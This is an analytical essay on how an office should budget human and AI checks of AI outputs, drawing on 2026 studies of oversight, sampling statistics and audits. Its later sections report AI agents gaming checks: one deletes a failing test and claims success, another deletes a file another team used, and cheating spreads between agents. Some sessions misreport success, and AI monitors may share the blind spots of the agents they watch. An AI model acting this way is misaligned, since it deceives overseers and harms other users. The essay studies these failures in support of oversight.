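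Replacing the human judge with a cheaper AI would save more reviewer time, but Carro and colleagues found that debate did not consistently make AI judges more accurate. It raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.8% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop might be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier research on four kinds of oversight game, including debate. Debate did best for a given gap in ability between the judge and the AI under supervision, but every method succeeded less often as the supervised AI grew stronger.

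### Splitting the memo into parts

Decomposition means splitting a judgment into smaller ones. An AI could break the memo's conclusion into four claims:

1. The rules require firms to report supplier payments.
2. They exempt payments under $1,000.
3. All the office's supplier payments are under $1,000.
4. Nothing else in the rules takes those payments outside the exemption.

A reviewer with links to the rules can confirm the first two in minutes and settle the third with a database query. The memo's error is in the fourth, and checking that means reading the rest of the rules, which is most of the original job.

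*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) states that splitting helps only if people find each part easier to judge correctly than the whole. The list of parts must also be complete, and someone must confirm that the parts together justify the conclusion. An AI that overlooked the exclusion when it wrote the memo may well leave the fourth claim off the list.

Xu and colleagues saw a failure of this kind. Their AI split each question into parts, answered the ones it was confident about and passed the rest to people. Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long texts and by 10 on questions that needed a fact search. It didn't change on three sets of questions about spotting deception, and it fell by about 42 points on one set of hard science questions. On the deception questions, the AI had broken down the subject of the conversation, such as gardening advice, but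 never included a part about whether the speaker was behaving suspiciously. Each set had few questions, so these effect sizes are rough.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence on the detection rate, from a larger experiment. It collected judgments from 416 people on 3,957 questions, most of them related to overseeing AI, and took the most common answer from each group of three. Groups who worked through subtasks prepared by Google's Gemini were right 64.5% of the time, compared with 62.5% for unaided groups.

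Despite that small improvement, people got worse at correcting Gemini's mistakes, which is the part that matters for checking. On the questions that Gemini got wrong when it worked alone, people's accuracy fell from 36.2% without help to 21.8% with it. In every 100 questions, people corrected about 13 of Gemini's mistakes without help and about 8 with it. They more than made up for this by agreeing with Gemini more often when it was right. On one dataset, Gemini had already filled in an answer for 96% of the subtasks, so people were mostly reviewing its answers again, in smaller pieces. The comparison was observational, so it doesn't establish cause.

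If the memo reviewers changed in the same way, the lower detection rate would cost the office 0.2 × 0.144 × $20,000 = $576 a memo. They would also object to fewer correct memos, since disagreement with the AI's right answers fell by 11.5 percentage points. By the formula for wrongful rejections, this would make up for the loss only if rejecting a good memo cost more than about $6,300. An office that judged the tool by overall accuracy would adopt it even if rejecting a good memo cost less than that.

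A clearer layout can reduce c without any such loss. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a display that lists a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent made. People using it found errors faster and felt surer of their judgments, but they were no more accurate. The added confidence is a risk if it leads reviewers to stop checking sooner.

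### When the checker shares the author's blind spots

The main objection to all three methods is that the helper may make the same mistakes as the author. Catalini and colleagues argue that, for this reason, using AI to verify AI "manufactures false confidence". According to the post version of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, errors in AI research are correlated because AI agents share weights, training processes and data, and because separate pieces of research share methods and assumptions. Human researchers also share biases.

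The office's 50 weekly memos contain ten errors on average, which together cost $200,000. Suppose nine are slips such as a wrong date, at $2,000 each, and the tenth is the missing exclusion, at $182,000. An AI checker finds all nine slips but misses the exclusion because its training texts rarely mention it. The author missed it for the same reason. The checker catches 90% of the errors but prevents only 9% of the loss.

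The remaining loss is $3,640 a memo, but a manager who knew only the 90% figure would expect a tenth of the original loss, or $400. Suppose human reviewers would catch 31% of what is left, the rate Beck and colleagues' participants managed for errors about the rules. A $180 human check would then prevent about $1,130 of losses, but the manager would calculate that it prevents only $124 and cancel it. To make this decision correctly, the office needs to know the share of losses that the checker prevents, which it can find by measuring d separately for each kind of error and weighting it by cost.

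Adding checkers doesn't help much if they miss the same errors. Two independent checkers that each catch 90% of errors together miss 1%, but two that miss exactly the same errors still miss 10%. A model checking its own work is the extreme case, and its second check sometimes made the confidence scores worse.

Shi and colleagues measured how far real errors overlap. They used a correlation that is 0 when one source's mistakes say nothing about the other's and 1 when both are wrong on exactly the same questions. Between Claude Sonnet and Gemini, which come from different companies, it was 0.60. Between people and an AI it was 0.41. If two sources have the same error rate q and a correlation of φ, the second is right on this share of the questions that the first gets wrong:

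(1 − φ) × (1 − q)

At an error rate of 35%, close to that of people and models in the experiment, a second AI would be right on 26% of the questions the first AI got wrong, and a group of people would be right on 38%. If errors were independent, both figures would be 65%. Some of the overlap in errors is probably because some questions are hard for everyone, but it still makes a second opinion less useful.

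People therefore still know things that the AI doesn't. Unaided groups were right on 12.7% of all the questions while Sonnet was wrong. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%, against Sonnet's 65.3%. But it is hard to know which to believe. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of datasets, confidence measures and pairings, and even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better single source. Jain and colleagues did beat both sources on fact-checking by using the AI's confidence to choose between them, so this can work on some tasks. Shi and colleagues suggest having people decide before they see the AI's advice, but they haven't tested this.

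### When an AI checker starts from false information

An AI checker can also fail because of what someone tells it. In October 2026, Lijo tested an AI reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, on one-page briefs that each had nine figures from company filings. The reviewer could look up one line of a filing at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as a loss of 600 minutes. Checking all nine figures therefore took 27 minutes and was worthwhile if more than 4.5% of briefs were wrong.

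Lijo planted a wrong figure in 12 of 40 briefs (30%). When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer corrected all 12. When they gave it as 3%, the reviewer looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews and missed 9 wrong figures, leaving errors in 22.5% of briefs. Using the times that the instructions assigned to checks and errors, this saved an average of 21 minutes of checking per brief but lost 135 minutes to missed errors. The reviewer missed errors because it looked up fewer lines; whenever it looked up a line that exposed a wrong figure, it corrected the figure.

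Lijo told the reviewer to treat claims about the author's track record as unverified, but this barely helped. In 26 of 40 reviews, the reviewer called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing, and it missed seven errors.

The experiment tested one model on planted errors. At an error rate of 3%, the prices in the instructions made skipping the check cheaper, so the reviewer did what its instructions implied, and the fault was in the number. An office could avoid this by telling the AI to look up every figure, since a software lookup costs far less than three minutes of a person's time. That works for the nine figures but not for a missing exclusion, which isn't on any list.

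The other kind of misinformation is an assurance that somebody has already done the check. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had AI models look for security holes in short pieces of code, with notes from a static-analysis tool, which examines code without running it. Some notes were fabricated, and these were either false assurances that a necessary safeguard was present or false alarms that one was missing.

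False assurances reduced the detection of real holes by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the eleven model set-ups. One model, deepseek-chat, disputed false alarms in 80% of its answers but false assurances in only 28%. Yet when Liu and Gao asked it directly to verify each claim, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. This suggests it was able to check most of the assurances but usually didn't unless asked.

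Rewording the assurances as claims to verify seemed to work at first, but failed on new code. A separate verification step did better. One call to the model tested each claim against the code, and the prompt for the next call included which claims had failed. On new code with false assurances, deepseek-chat's accuracy rose from 54% to 66%. A second model's accuracy rose from 78% to 84%, which could be chance.

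A memo may contain the same kind of assurance, such as a statement that no other provision applies. An AI checker that accepts this statement without checking it will miss the exclusion. The office could add a separate step that collects every such statement and searches the rules for a counterexample to each.

### Research with a score and research without one

AI alignment research, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, shows how much replacing human judgment depends on having a good measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents try to reduce ten known failures in AI models, such as deception and flattery, all of which public benchmarks already measure. The agents repeatedly read the literature, proposed a training method, tried it and checked the score.

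Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between a model's starting score and a perfect one, depending on the failure. On deception they closed 85% on average, while ideas from experienced human researchers closed 20%. The researchers had up to eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, so the comparison favours the agents. The best methods also worked on larger models and on benchmarks the agents had never seen, which is better evidence that the methods do more than raise scores on the original test.

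The benchmark scored each proposal, so no person had to. People still had to choose the benchmarks, hold some back and look for cheating. An AI monitor found attempts to cheat in 39 of about 1,600 transcripts. The monitor, Claude Opus 4.8, was from the same family as the agents, so it could have missed kinds of cheating that they would also overlook. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating, since the agents' reasoning still tends to reveal it, but warns that this may not hold for future models.

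Choosing which research to do has no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked AI models which of two proposals for safety research was better, and compared their answers with the preferences of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, with a margin of error of about plus or minus 10 points. Guessing would give 50%, and *TASTE* estimates that another researcher would agree 77% of the time. Doing well on general tests of AI agents didn't guarantee good judgment on this one. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol were among the leading models on those tests but scored near chance here.

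Before discussion, researchers agreed with one another only about 53% of the time. To reach the 77%, Baig and colleagues had them discuss their disagreements in pairs, then kept only strongly held preferences with a clear difference in score. The benchmark therefore contains the easier cases. For the rest, it is hard to say what a correct AI judgment would be, and an office with a disputed regulatory question has the same difficulty.

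Even when work has a score, people can still have a lot to read. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three automated research projects at Arcadia Impact. Each run produced a couple of hundred pull requests full of jargon, and researchers who read the logs often got the wrong impression. The agents sometimes cheated, or raised a score in a way that missed the purpose of the task. People no longer did the research themselves, but they had to check whether the score still measured what they wanted.

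### Which human checks AI can replace

AI can do most of the checking when people can specify in advance what an error looks like and the evidence is available. For example, proof checkers can check the steps of a proof, and Claude Code's classifier blocked far more of the clearly dangerous commands than paid testers refused.

The office's form extractions come close. Suppose an AI checker compares each extraction with the form for 5 cents, catches 80% of the errors and wrongly flags 1% of the correct extractions. Checking all 5,000 forms costs $250. A person then reviews the 70 or so flagged forms for $70, and the office avoids $4,000 of losses. Having people check every form would at best have broken even. Shared blind spots are also less dangerous here, because the errors all cost about the same. The checker would still cover its cost if it caught only 10% of the errors.

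A cheap AI check can create expensive human work, as it does with the meeting summaries. At the same price, checking all 2,000 costs $100. If the checker finds half of the 100 errors, it could prevent $250 of losses. But if it also flags 5% of the correct summaries, people have to read about 145 summaries at $3 each, which costs $435. The check is worth doing only if the office accepts the AI's corrections without reading them, which is reasonable when a mistake costs $5.

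An AI critic is worth adding for the regulatory memos, but it doesn't replace the reviewer. It can check dates, citations and arithmetic, so the reviewer can spend the three hours on what the memo may have left out. Shortening the human check in proportion to the errors the critic finds would repeat the mistake of the manager with the 90% figure.

The office also has to test the AI checker. It can plant errors in old memos, as it might to test human reviewers, and run the AI on hundreds of them without fatigue affecting the results. The planted errors should include missing exceptions and other costly faults, not just wrong dates. If an expert takes an hour to plant each of 20 such faults, the test costs $1,200, compared with $9,000 for one week of memo reviews. The office would have to repeat the test whenever the vendor changes the model, and the test would still cover only the kinds of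 fault the experts have thought of.

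## Checking a random sample

Planted errors can't reveal faults that nobody expected, so the office also needs people to check a random sample of the AI's real outputs. This audit sample helps them learn about the outputs as a whole.

The right audit sample depends on whether the office wants to measure an error rate, certify that the rate is below a limit, or discourage careless or gamed work. Reading 200 random meeting summaries would measure their 5% error rate to within about 3 percentage points, which is precise enough when the break-even rate is 60%. Certifying that the error rate for form extractions is below its break-even rate of 0.5% takes at least 600 checks. Checking even 20 outputs a week may make a contractor take more care, as long as the contractor can't predict which 20.

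### What a review of suspicious outputs leaves unmeasured

Reviewers who read only the 1,000 form extractions with the lowest confidence scores and find 20 errors can't tell whether the other 4,000 contain 5 errors or 50. Checking a random sample of 400 from those 4,000 can settle it. If the 4,000 contain 50 errors, the sample will contain about five on average, with less than a 1% chance of containing none. If they contain only 5, the sample will usually contain none or one.

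Medical researchers call the underlying mistake verification bias. It can arise when most of the patients who get the definitive test had a positive screening test. *Human-AI-Powered Hypothesis Testing* (Ham, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes showing that the analysis has to account for how the screening result affected who was verified. An office can still check suspicious outputs more often, as long as every output has a known chance of selection. If reviewers read all 1,000 low-confidence extractions and a random tenth of the rest, each error found in the random tenth counts as ten. Finding 20 errors in the first group and one in the second gives an estimate of 30 errors across all the extractions.

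Collections of complaints have a similar problem. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* lists 3,607 public reports of AI agents misbehaving, 121 of them severe. Nobody knows how many agent runs went unreported, so the list can show what kinds of failure occur but not how often. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, started instead from 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. This rate applies only to the kinds of session in the collection.

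### The rule of three

Suppose people check k random outputs and find nothing wrong. If the true error rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of this is

(1 − p)^k

The largest error rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result is the one that would produce a clean sample only 5% of the time. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives

k × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

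For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / k

After k random checks that find no errors, the office can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 3/k. This means that if the true rate were at or above that limit, all k checks would come back clean at most 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) for surgeons who had never had a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without the complication can rule out only a rate above about 3%.

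To certify that the error rate of the form extractions is below 0.5%, the office needs 3 / 0.005 = 600 checks that find no errors. In his illustration, Lijo does the same calculation with a threshold of 0.85% and gets 352 drafts.

A stream can easily fail this test even though it is good enough. If 0.1% of the extractions are wrong, which is a fifth of the limit, a sample of 600 will contain at least one error 45% of the time. The office can allow for this by planning a larger sample in which a few errors are acceptable.

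| Errors allowed | Checks needed to certify below 0.5% | Chance of passing if 0.1% are wrong | Chance of passing if 0.25% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 55% | 22% |
| 1 | 950 | 75% | 31% |
| 2 | 1,260 | 87% | 39% |
| 5 | 2,100 | 98% | 57% |

A stream whose true error rate is half the limit has only a 57% chance of passing, even after 2,100 checks. *CORE-RL* (2026), which covers certifying AI systems that learn by trial and error, explains that telling a system just under the limit from one just over it takes rapidly more evidence as the two get closer to the limit. The office estimates that the error rate for the form extractions is exactly at the 0.5% limit, so that stream should fail if the estimate is right.

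The office has to choose a row of the table before it starts checking. If it plans 600 checks, finds one error and then extends the sample to 950 in the hope of finding no more, a stream with an error rate at the limit gets two chances to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%.

The rule also assumes that the checker notices every error. If the checker notices only 80% of them, 600 clean checks show only that the rate of errors the checker would notice is below 0.5%. The office needs 750 clean checks to show that the total error rate is below 0.5%. Participants in Beck and colleagues' study caught 31% of errors about the rules, and at that rate the office would need more than 1,900.

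With a perfect checker, the break-even error rate is c / L, so the office needs about 3L / c clean checks to certify that a stream is below that rate. At c each, those checks cost about 3L, or three times the loss from one error, regardless of what a single check costs. For the form extractions that is $600, which is well worth spending if it lets the office stop spending $5,000 a week on checking all of them.

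### A limit is not a best estimate

After 600 clean checks, 0.5% is a cautious upper limit on the error rate, and the likely rate is much lower, so the office shouldn't use 0.5% as the error rate in the break-even rule. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows that using the limit in a further calculation can even lead to an incautious result.

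Winkler and his co-authors use the example of Smith's newborn daughter, the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. The rule of three puts the test's false-positive rate below 0.023%, and at that limit the baby had a 1.8% chance of having the disorder. Because a higher false-positive rate makes a positive result less alarming, using the cautious limit understated her risk. When they combined the test record with expert opinion, they got an average false-positive rate of one in 14,000 and calculated a 5.3% chance.

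For a decision about average cost, the office needs the average of the plausible error rates. If it starts by treating every rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, the average after k clean checks is 1 / (k + 2), so about 200 clean checks bring it down to 0.5%. Under another standard starting assumption, also meant to be neutral, about 100 clean checks are enough. Winkler and colleagues conclude that no starting assumption is neutral when the sample contains no errors, and that people should use what they know. An office that has seen similar forms go wrong one time in 200 should build that into its starting assumption. I would keep the 95% limit for cases where the office has to convince someone who may not share its starting assumptions, such as a client or a regulator.

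### Why a clean sample can't rule out a rare disaster

Now suppose an error costs $50 million and a check costs $100. The break-even error rate is 100 / 50,000,000, or two in a million. Certifying that the AI's error rate is below that takes 3 / 0.000002 = 1.5 million checks that find no errors, which would cost $150 million. If the AI produces 200 such outputs a week, the office would need 144 years to collect that many.

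A smaller sample helps very little. If people checked 600 outputs and found no errors, the error rate could still be as high as 0.5%, which would mean an expected loss of $250,000 per output.

Self-driving cars have the same problem. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles* reports a calculation by RAND Corporation researchers that cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, a rate of at most 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. This is the rule of three with miles in place of outputs. The RAND report itself, Kalra and Paddock's *Driving to Safety*, concludes that test-driving alone cannot provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries, since existing fleets would need tens or even hundreds of years to drive enough miles.

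Better statistical methods can somewhat reduce the number of tests needed, but they don't remove the difficulty. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) presents a method for limiting the chance that an AI will fail in a way its testers haven't seen. The method treats all failures alike, so, as the paper acknowledges, it cannot address an unseen failure that is improbable but very harmful.

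The office therefore has to deal with rare disasters mainly by limiting what the AI can do. If the AI can't make a payment over $100,000 until a person has checked and approved it, the loss from one unapproved payment is at most $100,000. The break-even rate then rises to 0.1%, and 3,000 clean checks are enough.

Another approach is to require two failures before harm can occur. Suppose a wrong payment leaves the office only if the AI enters the wrong account and the bank's comparison of names also fails. If each failure happens less than 0.14% of the time and the two are independent, both happen together less than twice in a million. Testing for each failure separately takes about 2,100 clean checks per failure, instead of 1.5 million for the two together. But the calculation is wrong if the failures have a common cause, such as a forged invoice with a matching forged account name, and neither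 test would reveal this. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which certifies AI agents on tasks with several steps, warns that such certificates depend on assumptions the audits do not test, and that changing those assumptions can substantially change the result.

### Dividing a sample between streams

Measuring is easier than certifying because the office only needs a reasonably precise estimate. Suppose it wants to estimate its total weekly loss from AI errors before deciding whether to check any stream in full. Sampling the same share of every stream would waste checks, because most would go to form extractions and meeting summaries, while most of the loss comes from the memos.

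The statistician Jerzy Neyman published the standard solution in 1934. In the version that allows for different checking costs, the number of outputs to sample from a stream is proportional to

N × S / √c

N is the number of outputs in the stream and S is the standard deviation of the loss per output, a measure of how much losses vary. If each output causes a loss of L with probability p and no loss otherwise, S is L × √(p × (1 − p)).

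The square root comes from comparing how much one more check reduces the variance of the estimated total in each stream. With n outputs sampled, a stream adds about N² × S² / n to that variance. Another check reduces this by about N² × S² / n², or N² × S² / (n² × c) per dollar. In the best plan, the last dollar spent on each stream reduces the variance by the same amount, and solving for n gives the formula.

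| Stream | Outputs (N) | Spread of loss (S) | Cost of a check (c) | Share of sampled items | Share of the money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Meeting summaries | 2,000 | $1.09 | $3 | 1% | Under 1% |
| B. Form extractions | 5,000 | $14.11 | $1 | 41% | 1% |
| C. Payment changes | 200 | $1,400 | $15 | 42% | 17% |
| D. Regulatory memos | 50 | $8,000 | $180 | 17% | 82% |

A sample of 200 then contains about 81 form extractions, 83 payment changes, 34 memos and one meeting summary, and costs about $7,500 to check. The estimate of the week's total loss, which averages $245,500, has a standard error of about $46,000. If the office spent the same money checking an equal share of every stream, it could check more than 2,300 outputs, but the standard error would be about $86,000.

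The office needs p and L to use the formula, but they are part of what it wants to find out. It can start with rough estimates and revise the allocation after the first few weeks. It should also keep a minimum sample in each stream, because checking one meeting summary a week would not reveal that the summaries had suddenly become much worse.

Once the office checks every payment change and memo, as the break-even rule recommends, those outputs need no further sampling, apart from an occasional second check to see what the reviewers missed. About 98% of the remaining sample should then go to the form extractions.

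### Sampling dollars

Neyman's formula treats all payment changes alike, though one may affect $200 and another $100,000. Financial auditors handle this with monetary-unit sampling. They select individual dollars and check the item each one belongs to, so larger items are more likely to be checked.

Suppose the week's 200 payment changes cover $1 million and the auditor wants a sample of 50. The auditor lines up the payments, picks a random starting point in the first $20,000, and selects the payment containing that dollar and each 20,000th dollar after it. A $200 payment has a 1% chance of being selected, and a $10,000 payment has a 50% chance. Any payment of $20,000 or more is certain to be selected.

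If a selected $5,000 payment should have been $3,000, 40% of it is wrong. The selected dollar stands for $20,000, so the auditor adds 40% of that, or $8,000, to the estimated overpayment. If all 50 selections are right, the rule of three, applied to dollars, gives an upper limit of about 3/50, or 6%, on the share of the money that is wrong, which is $60,000.

The method works well for catching overpayments but is poor at finding amounts that are too small. If the AI records a $100,000 payment as $100, the entry has only a 0.5% chance of being selected, and a payment that the AI leaves out cannot be selected at all. The office can avoid part of this problem by selecting from the suppliers' invoices instead of the AI's entries. The regulatory memos have no amounts attached, so somebody would first have to estimate how much money depends on each one.

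### Adding cheap AI judgments to a few human ones

An AI checker can judge every output in a stream, but its errors would distort the result. Prediction-powered inference, which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects for this using a small sample of outputs checked by people.

Suppose an AI checker flags 8% of the week's 2,000 meeting summaries as wrong. People read a random 200 and find that 6% are wrong, while the AI flagged 9% of the same 200. The AI's figure for the sample was 3 percentage points too high, so the office subtracts 3 from 8 and estimates that 5% of all the summaries are wrong. This estimate is better than the human figure of 6% because the sample happened to contain a larger share of doubtful summaries than the full 2,000.

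In this basic form, roughly speaking, the AI checker improves the estimate only if it disagrees with people less often than the outputs are wrong. That is achievable for summaries with a 5% error rate. For form extractions, the checker would have to agree with people more than 199 times in 200, or the office would have to give its judgments less weight.

In September 2026, Ham and colleagues described SCALE, a method that decides for each item in turn whether to ask an AI, a person, or an AI and then a person if the AI's report leaves enough doubt. It stops when the evidence is strong enough. Because it accounts for what the AI reported before each human check, it can choose doubtful items for people to check without verification bias.

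In a simulation, the task was to decide whether 10% or 20% of items were positive, with at most a 1% chance of error either way. The simulated AI was right 80% of the time and people were always right. Obtaining an item cost 1 unit, an AI judgment 1 unit and a human judgment 10 units. Using only people cost 1,718 units. Using only the AI cost 2,021, because its errors meant that many more items were needed. SCALE cost 1,093, which was 36% less than using only people.

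Mixing human and AI judgments saved about 20% when a human judgment cost 5 or 20 units. It saved essentially nothing at 2 units, when it was best to rely only on people, or at 50, when it was best to rely only on the AI.

Expecting a 36% saving on the form extractions would be a mistake. The difference between 10% and 20% is large, and errors are common at either rate. An AI that wrongly flagged a fifth of correct extractions would flag about 1,000 of them a week, along with 20 real errors. Using SCALE also requires knowing how accurate the AI is. If that is unknown, Ham and colleagues have people label items until they have enough correct and wrong ones, and finding even 50 wrong extractions would take about 10,000 human checks. The method looks much better suited to the memos, where one in five is wrong and a human check costs $180.

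### When errors respond to the checks

All these calculations assume that errors don't depend on the checking policy. This was reasonable for Deming's rule, since a factory's tests don't change how its circuits fail. It is less reasonable for an AI that was trained to pass checks, or that can see which tests its work has to pass. If the reward depends on the check, the AI may learn to pass the check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking.

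Zhang describes an agent that had to convert a set of software tests. It deleted a failing test and reported that the tests were converted. Anyone who only ran the remaining tests would have seen them all pass. In another case, from a safety test, an agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a large file that another team was using. Someone who checked only the free space would have found nothing wrong.

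Some models cheat far more often than others. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. In December 2026 the rates ranged from under 1% to more than 60%, as Faisal reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026). An office can't use these figures as its own error rates, because its tasks differ from the scenarios. But it should expect a change of model to change both how many errors there are and which ones get past its checks.

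Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When the agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round. Of those that saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Rejecting the cheat gave little protection, since 34% still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. The office should therefore keep rejected work out of any record that other agents can read.

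This spread also undermines the rule of three. In networks of 256 agents, Vaid found that 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Errors there cluster, so 600 clean outputs from one cluster are much weaker evidence than 600 from across the network. A sample should cover many agents and many days.

Random selection helps because nobody can tell in advance which outputs will be checked. Suppose a contractor saves $2 by not reading an AI's form extraction before passing it on. The office checks a random 5% of forms, and a check detects the skipped reading 80% of the time. The contractor then has a 4% chance of being caught each time, so a penalty of more than $50 makes skipping lose money on average. If the office instead checks every twentieth form, the contractor can read only those and skip the rest, whatever the penalty. The office should draw the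 sample after the work is finished and hide it from both the contractor and the AI.

The discouraging effect can justify checks that the break-even rule rejects. In *The Choice of Lot Inspection Plans on the Basis of Cost*, Satterthwaite and Grad noted that some factory inspection is justified in practice even when their formulas call for none, because it puts pressure on the supplier to improve later batches. At the office, randomly checking 250 form extractions a week costs $250. If dropping the checks let the error rate drift from 0.5% to 0.6%, the office would lose an extra $1,000 a week.

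An AI does not pay penalties, so a random check discourages it from cheating only if the developer trains it on the results, or if it changes its behaviour when its instructions mention the checks. Otherwise the office has to act on the results itself, by restricting or replacing the AI. Training on the results could leave the AI with only the kinds of cheating that checkers miss.

Random sampling can still miss some kinds of fault more often than others, depending on what reviewers check. If they compare account numbers and never look at payment dates, they will miss a wrong date whether they review 5% of payments or all of them. The office can vary what its reviewers examine as well as which outputs they examine, perhaps by having them trace a few payments back to the supplier. Gray Swan similarly keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data.

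Unpredictable selection does not prevent honest mistakes. An AI that misreads blurred handwriting will misread just as much of it under a random audit. If people check one payment in twenty after the money has been sent, the other nineteen have been sent too, whether or not they were correct.

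## Dividing a limited budget of reviewer time

The office doesn't have enough reviewer time for every check that would save more than it costs. Suppose its oversight budget is 120 reviewer hours, or 7,200 minutes, a week. Checking every payment change would take 3,000 minutes and every regulatory memo 9,000, so those two streams alone would need 200 hours.

When time is short, a check has to save more than it costs, and it also has to save more than anything else the reviewer could do in the same minutes. The office should therefore rank checks by the loss they prevent per minute. If a check takes m minutes, that is

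p × d × L / m

and reviewers should spend their next minute wherever this figure is highest. Any other plan leaves room for a profitable swap. If a minute on payment changes prevents $12 of losses and a minute on memos prevents $9, moving a minute from memos to payment changes gains $3, and this stays true until no unchecked payment changes remain.

Suppose reviewers catch 90% of the errors in every stream except the memos, where they catch only 40% because the errors are usually omissions.

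| Stream | Expected loss per minute of checking (p × L / m) | Loss prevented per minute (p × d × L / m) | Minutes to check the whole stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Meeting summaries | $0.083 | $0.075 | 6,000 |
| B. Form extractions | $1.00 | $0.90 | 5,000 |
| C. Payment changes | $13.33 | $12.00 | 3,000 |
| D. Regulatory memos | $22.22 | $8.89 | 9,000 |

Reviewers should check all 200 payment changes first, then spend the remaining 70 hours on 23 memos. This order takes into account the chance that a reviewer will detect an error. Without that factor, the memos would come first.

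| Plan | What reviewers check each week | Loss prevented |
|---|---|---|
| Payment changes first | 200 payment changes, 23 memos | $72,800 |
| Memos first | 40 memos | $64,000 |
| Equal time for each stream | 600 summaries, 1,800 extractions, 120 payment changes, 10 memos | $39,400 |

The order depends on a detection rate that the office knows only roughly. Memos would come first if reviewers caught more than 54% of the errors in them. But choosing the wrong order costs little if the true rate is close to 54%. If it were 60% and the office still put payment changes first, the office would lose $4,800 a week compared with the best plan. It would lose about $33,000 a week by giving every stream equal time, although that looks fair and needs no estimates.

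### What another minute is worth

Under the best plan, an extra minute of reviewer time would go to a memo and prevent about $8.90 of losses. That minute costs $1 in wages, so the office should hire more reviewers. Another 80 hours of review a week would cover the remaining 27 memos and prevent $43,200 of losses for $4,800 in wages.

The next priority is the 20% of form extractions with the lowest confidence scores. About 2% of them are wrong, so checking them prevents $3.60 in losses per minute. That is well above a reviewer's wage, but reviewers' current work prevents $8.90 per minute, so these extractions have to wait until the office has more reviewers. Checking the other 80% prevents only about 23 cents per minute, which doesn't justify a reviewer's wage at any budget.

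Managers can decide whether to check a single output, without solving the whole problem again, by applying the break-even rule with each minute valued at $8.90 instead of $1. A 15-minute check then costs $133. With a 2% chance of error and a 90% detection rate, a payment change is worth checking only if an error in it would lose more than about $7,400. If the possible loss is smaller, reviewers' time is better spent reading another memo.

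Limited reviewer time is also a reason to make each check shorter. If detection follows Lijo's exponential curve, reviewers find the most errors in the first minutes of a check, and the best plan gives every payment change about 8.5 minutes and every memo about 110. That plan prevents roughly $82,800 in losses, $10,000 more than full-length checks of fewer outputs. The gain depends heavily on the curve, so before adopting shorter checks, the office should test them on memos with known faults.

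### Keeping some time for random audits

The ranking will never select a random audit, because a minute spent on a randomly chosen form extraction prevents 90 cents of losses and there is always a higher-ranked memo waiting. But the ranking relies on estimates of p, d and L that can go out of date, and reviewers who only follow the ranking won't look at the streams where they would discover the change. The office therefore has to set audit time aside first and divide what is left.

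Suppose the office reserves 200 minutes a week to check 200 random extractions. This prevents about $1,600 less in losses each week than spending the time on memos. If a client then redesigns a form and the error rate jumps from 0.5% to 4.1%, losses rise by $36,000 a week. The sample would contain about eight errors, so reviewers would almost certainly notice in the first week. If clients would otherwise have reported the problem after eight weeks, the audit saves seven weeks of extra losses, or $252,000, enough to cover about three years of audits.

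Tripling the sample to 600, the number needed for certification, would cost about $4,800 a week but hardly help reviewers discover a jump that large any sooner. Some of the reserved time would be better used to plant errors in memos and measure how many reviewers catch, since the whole order of the plan depends on whether they catch 40% or 60%.

### The Swedish mammography trial

The best field evidence on dividing experts' time by an AI's risk score comes from MASAI, the Swedish breast-screening trial that Sánchez reviews. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to this standard reading or to reading with AI support.

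In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe how an AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, they could also see marks on suspicious areas, after a first look without the marks. A radiologist made every decision, including whether to clear a woman.

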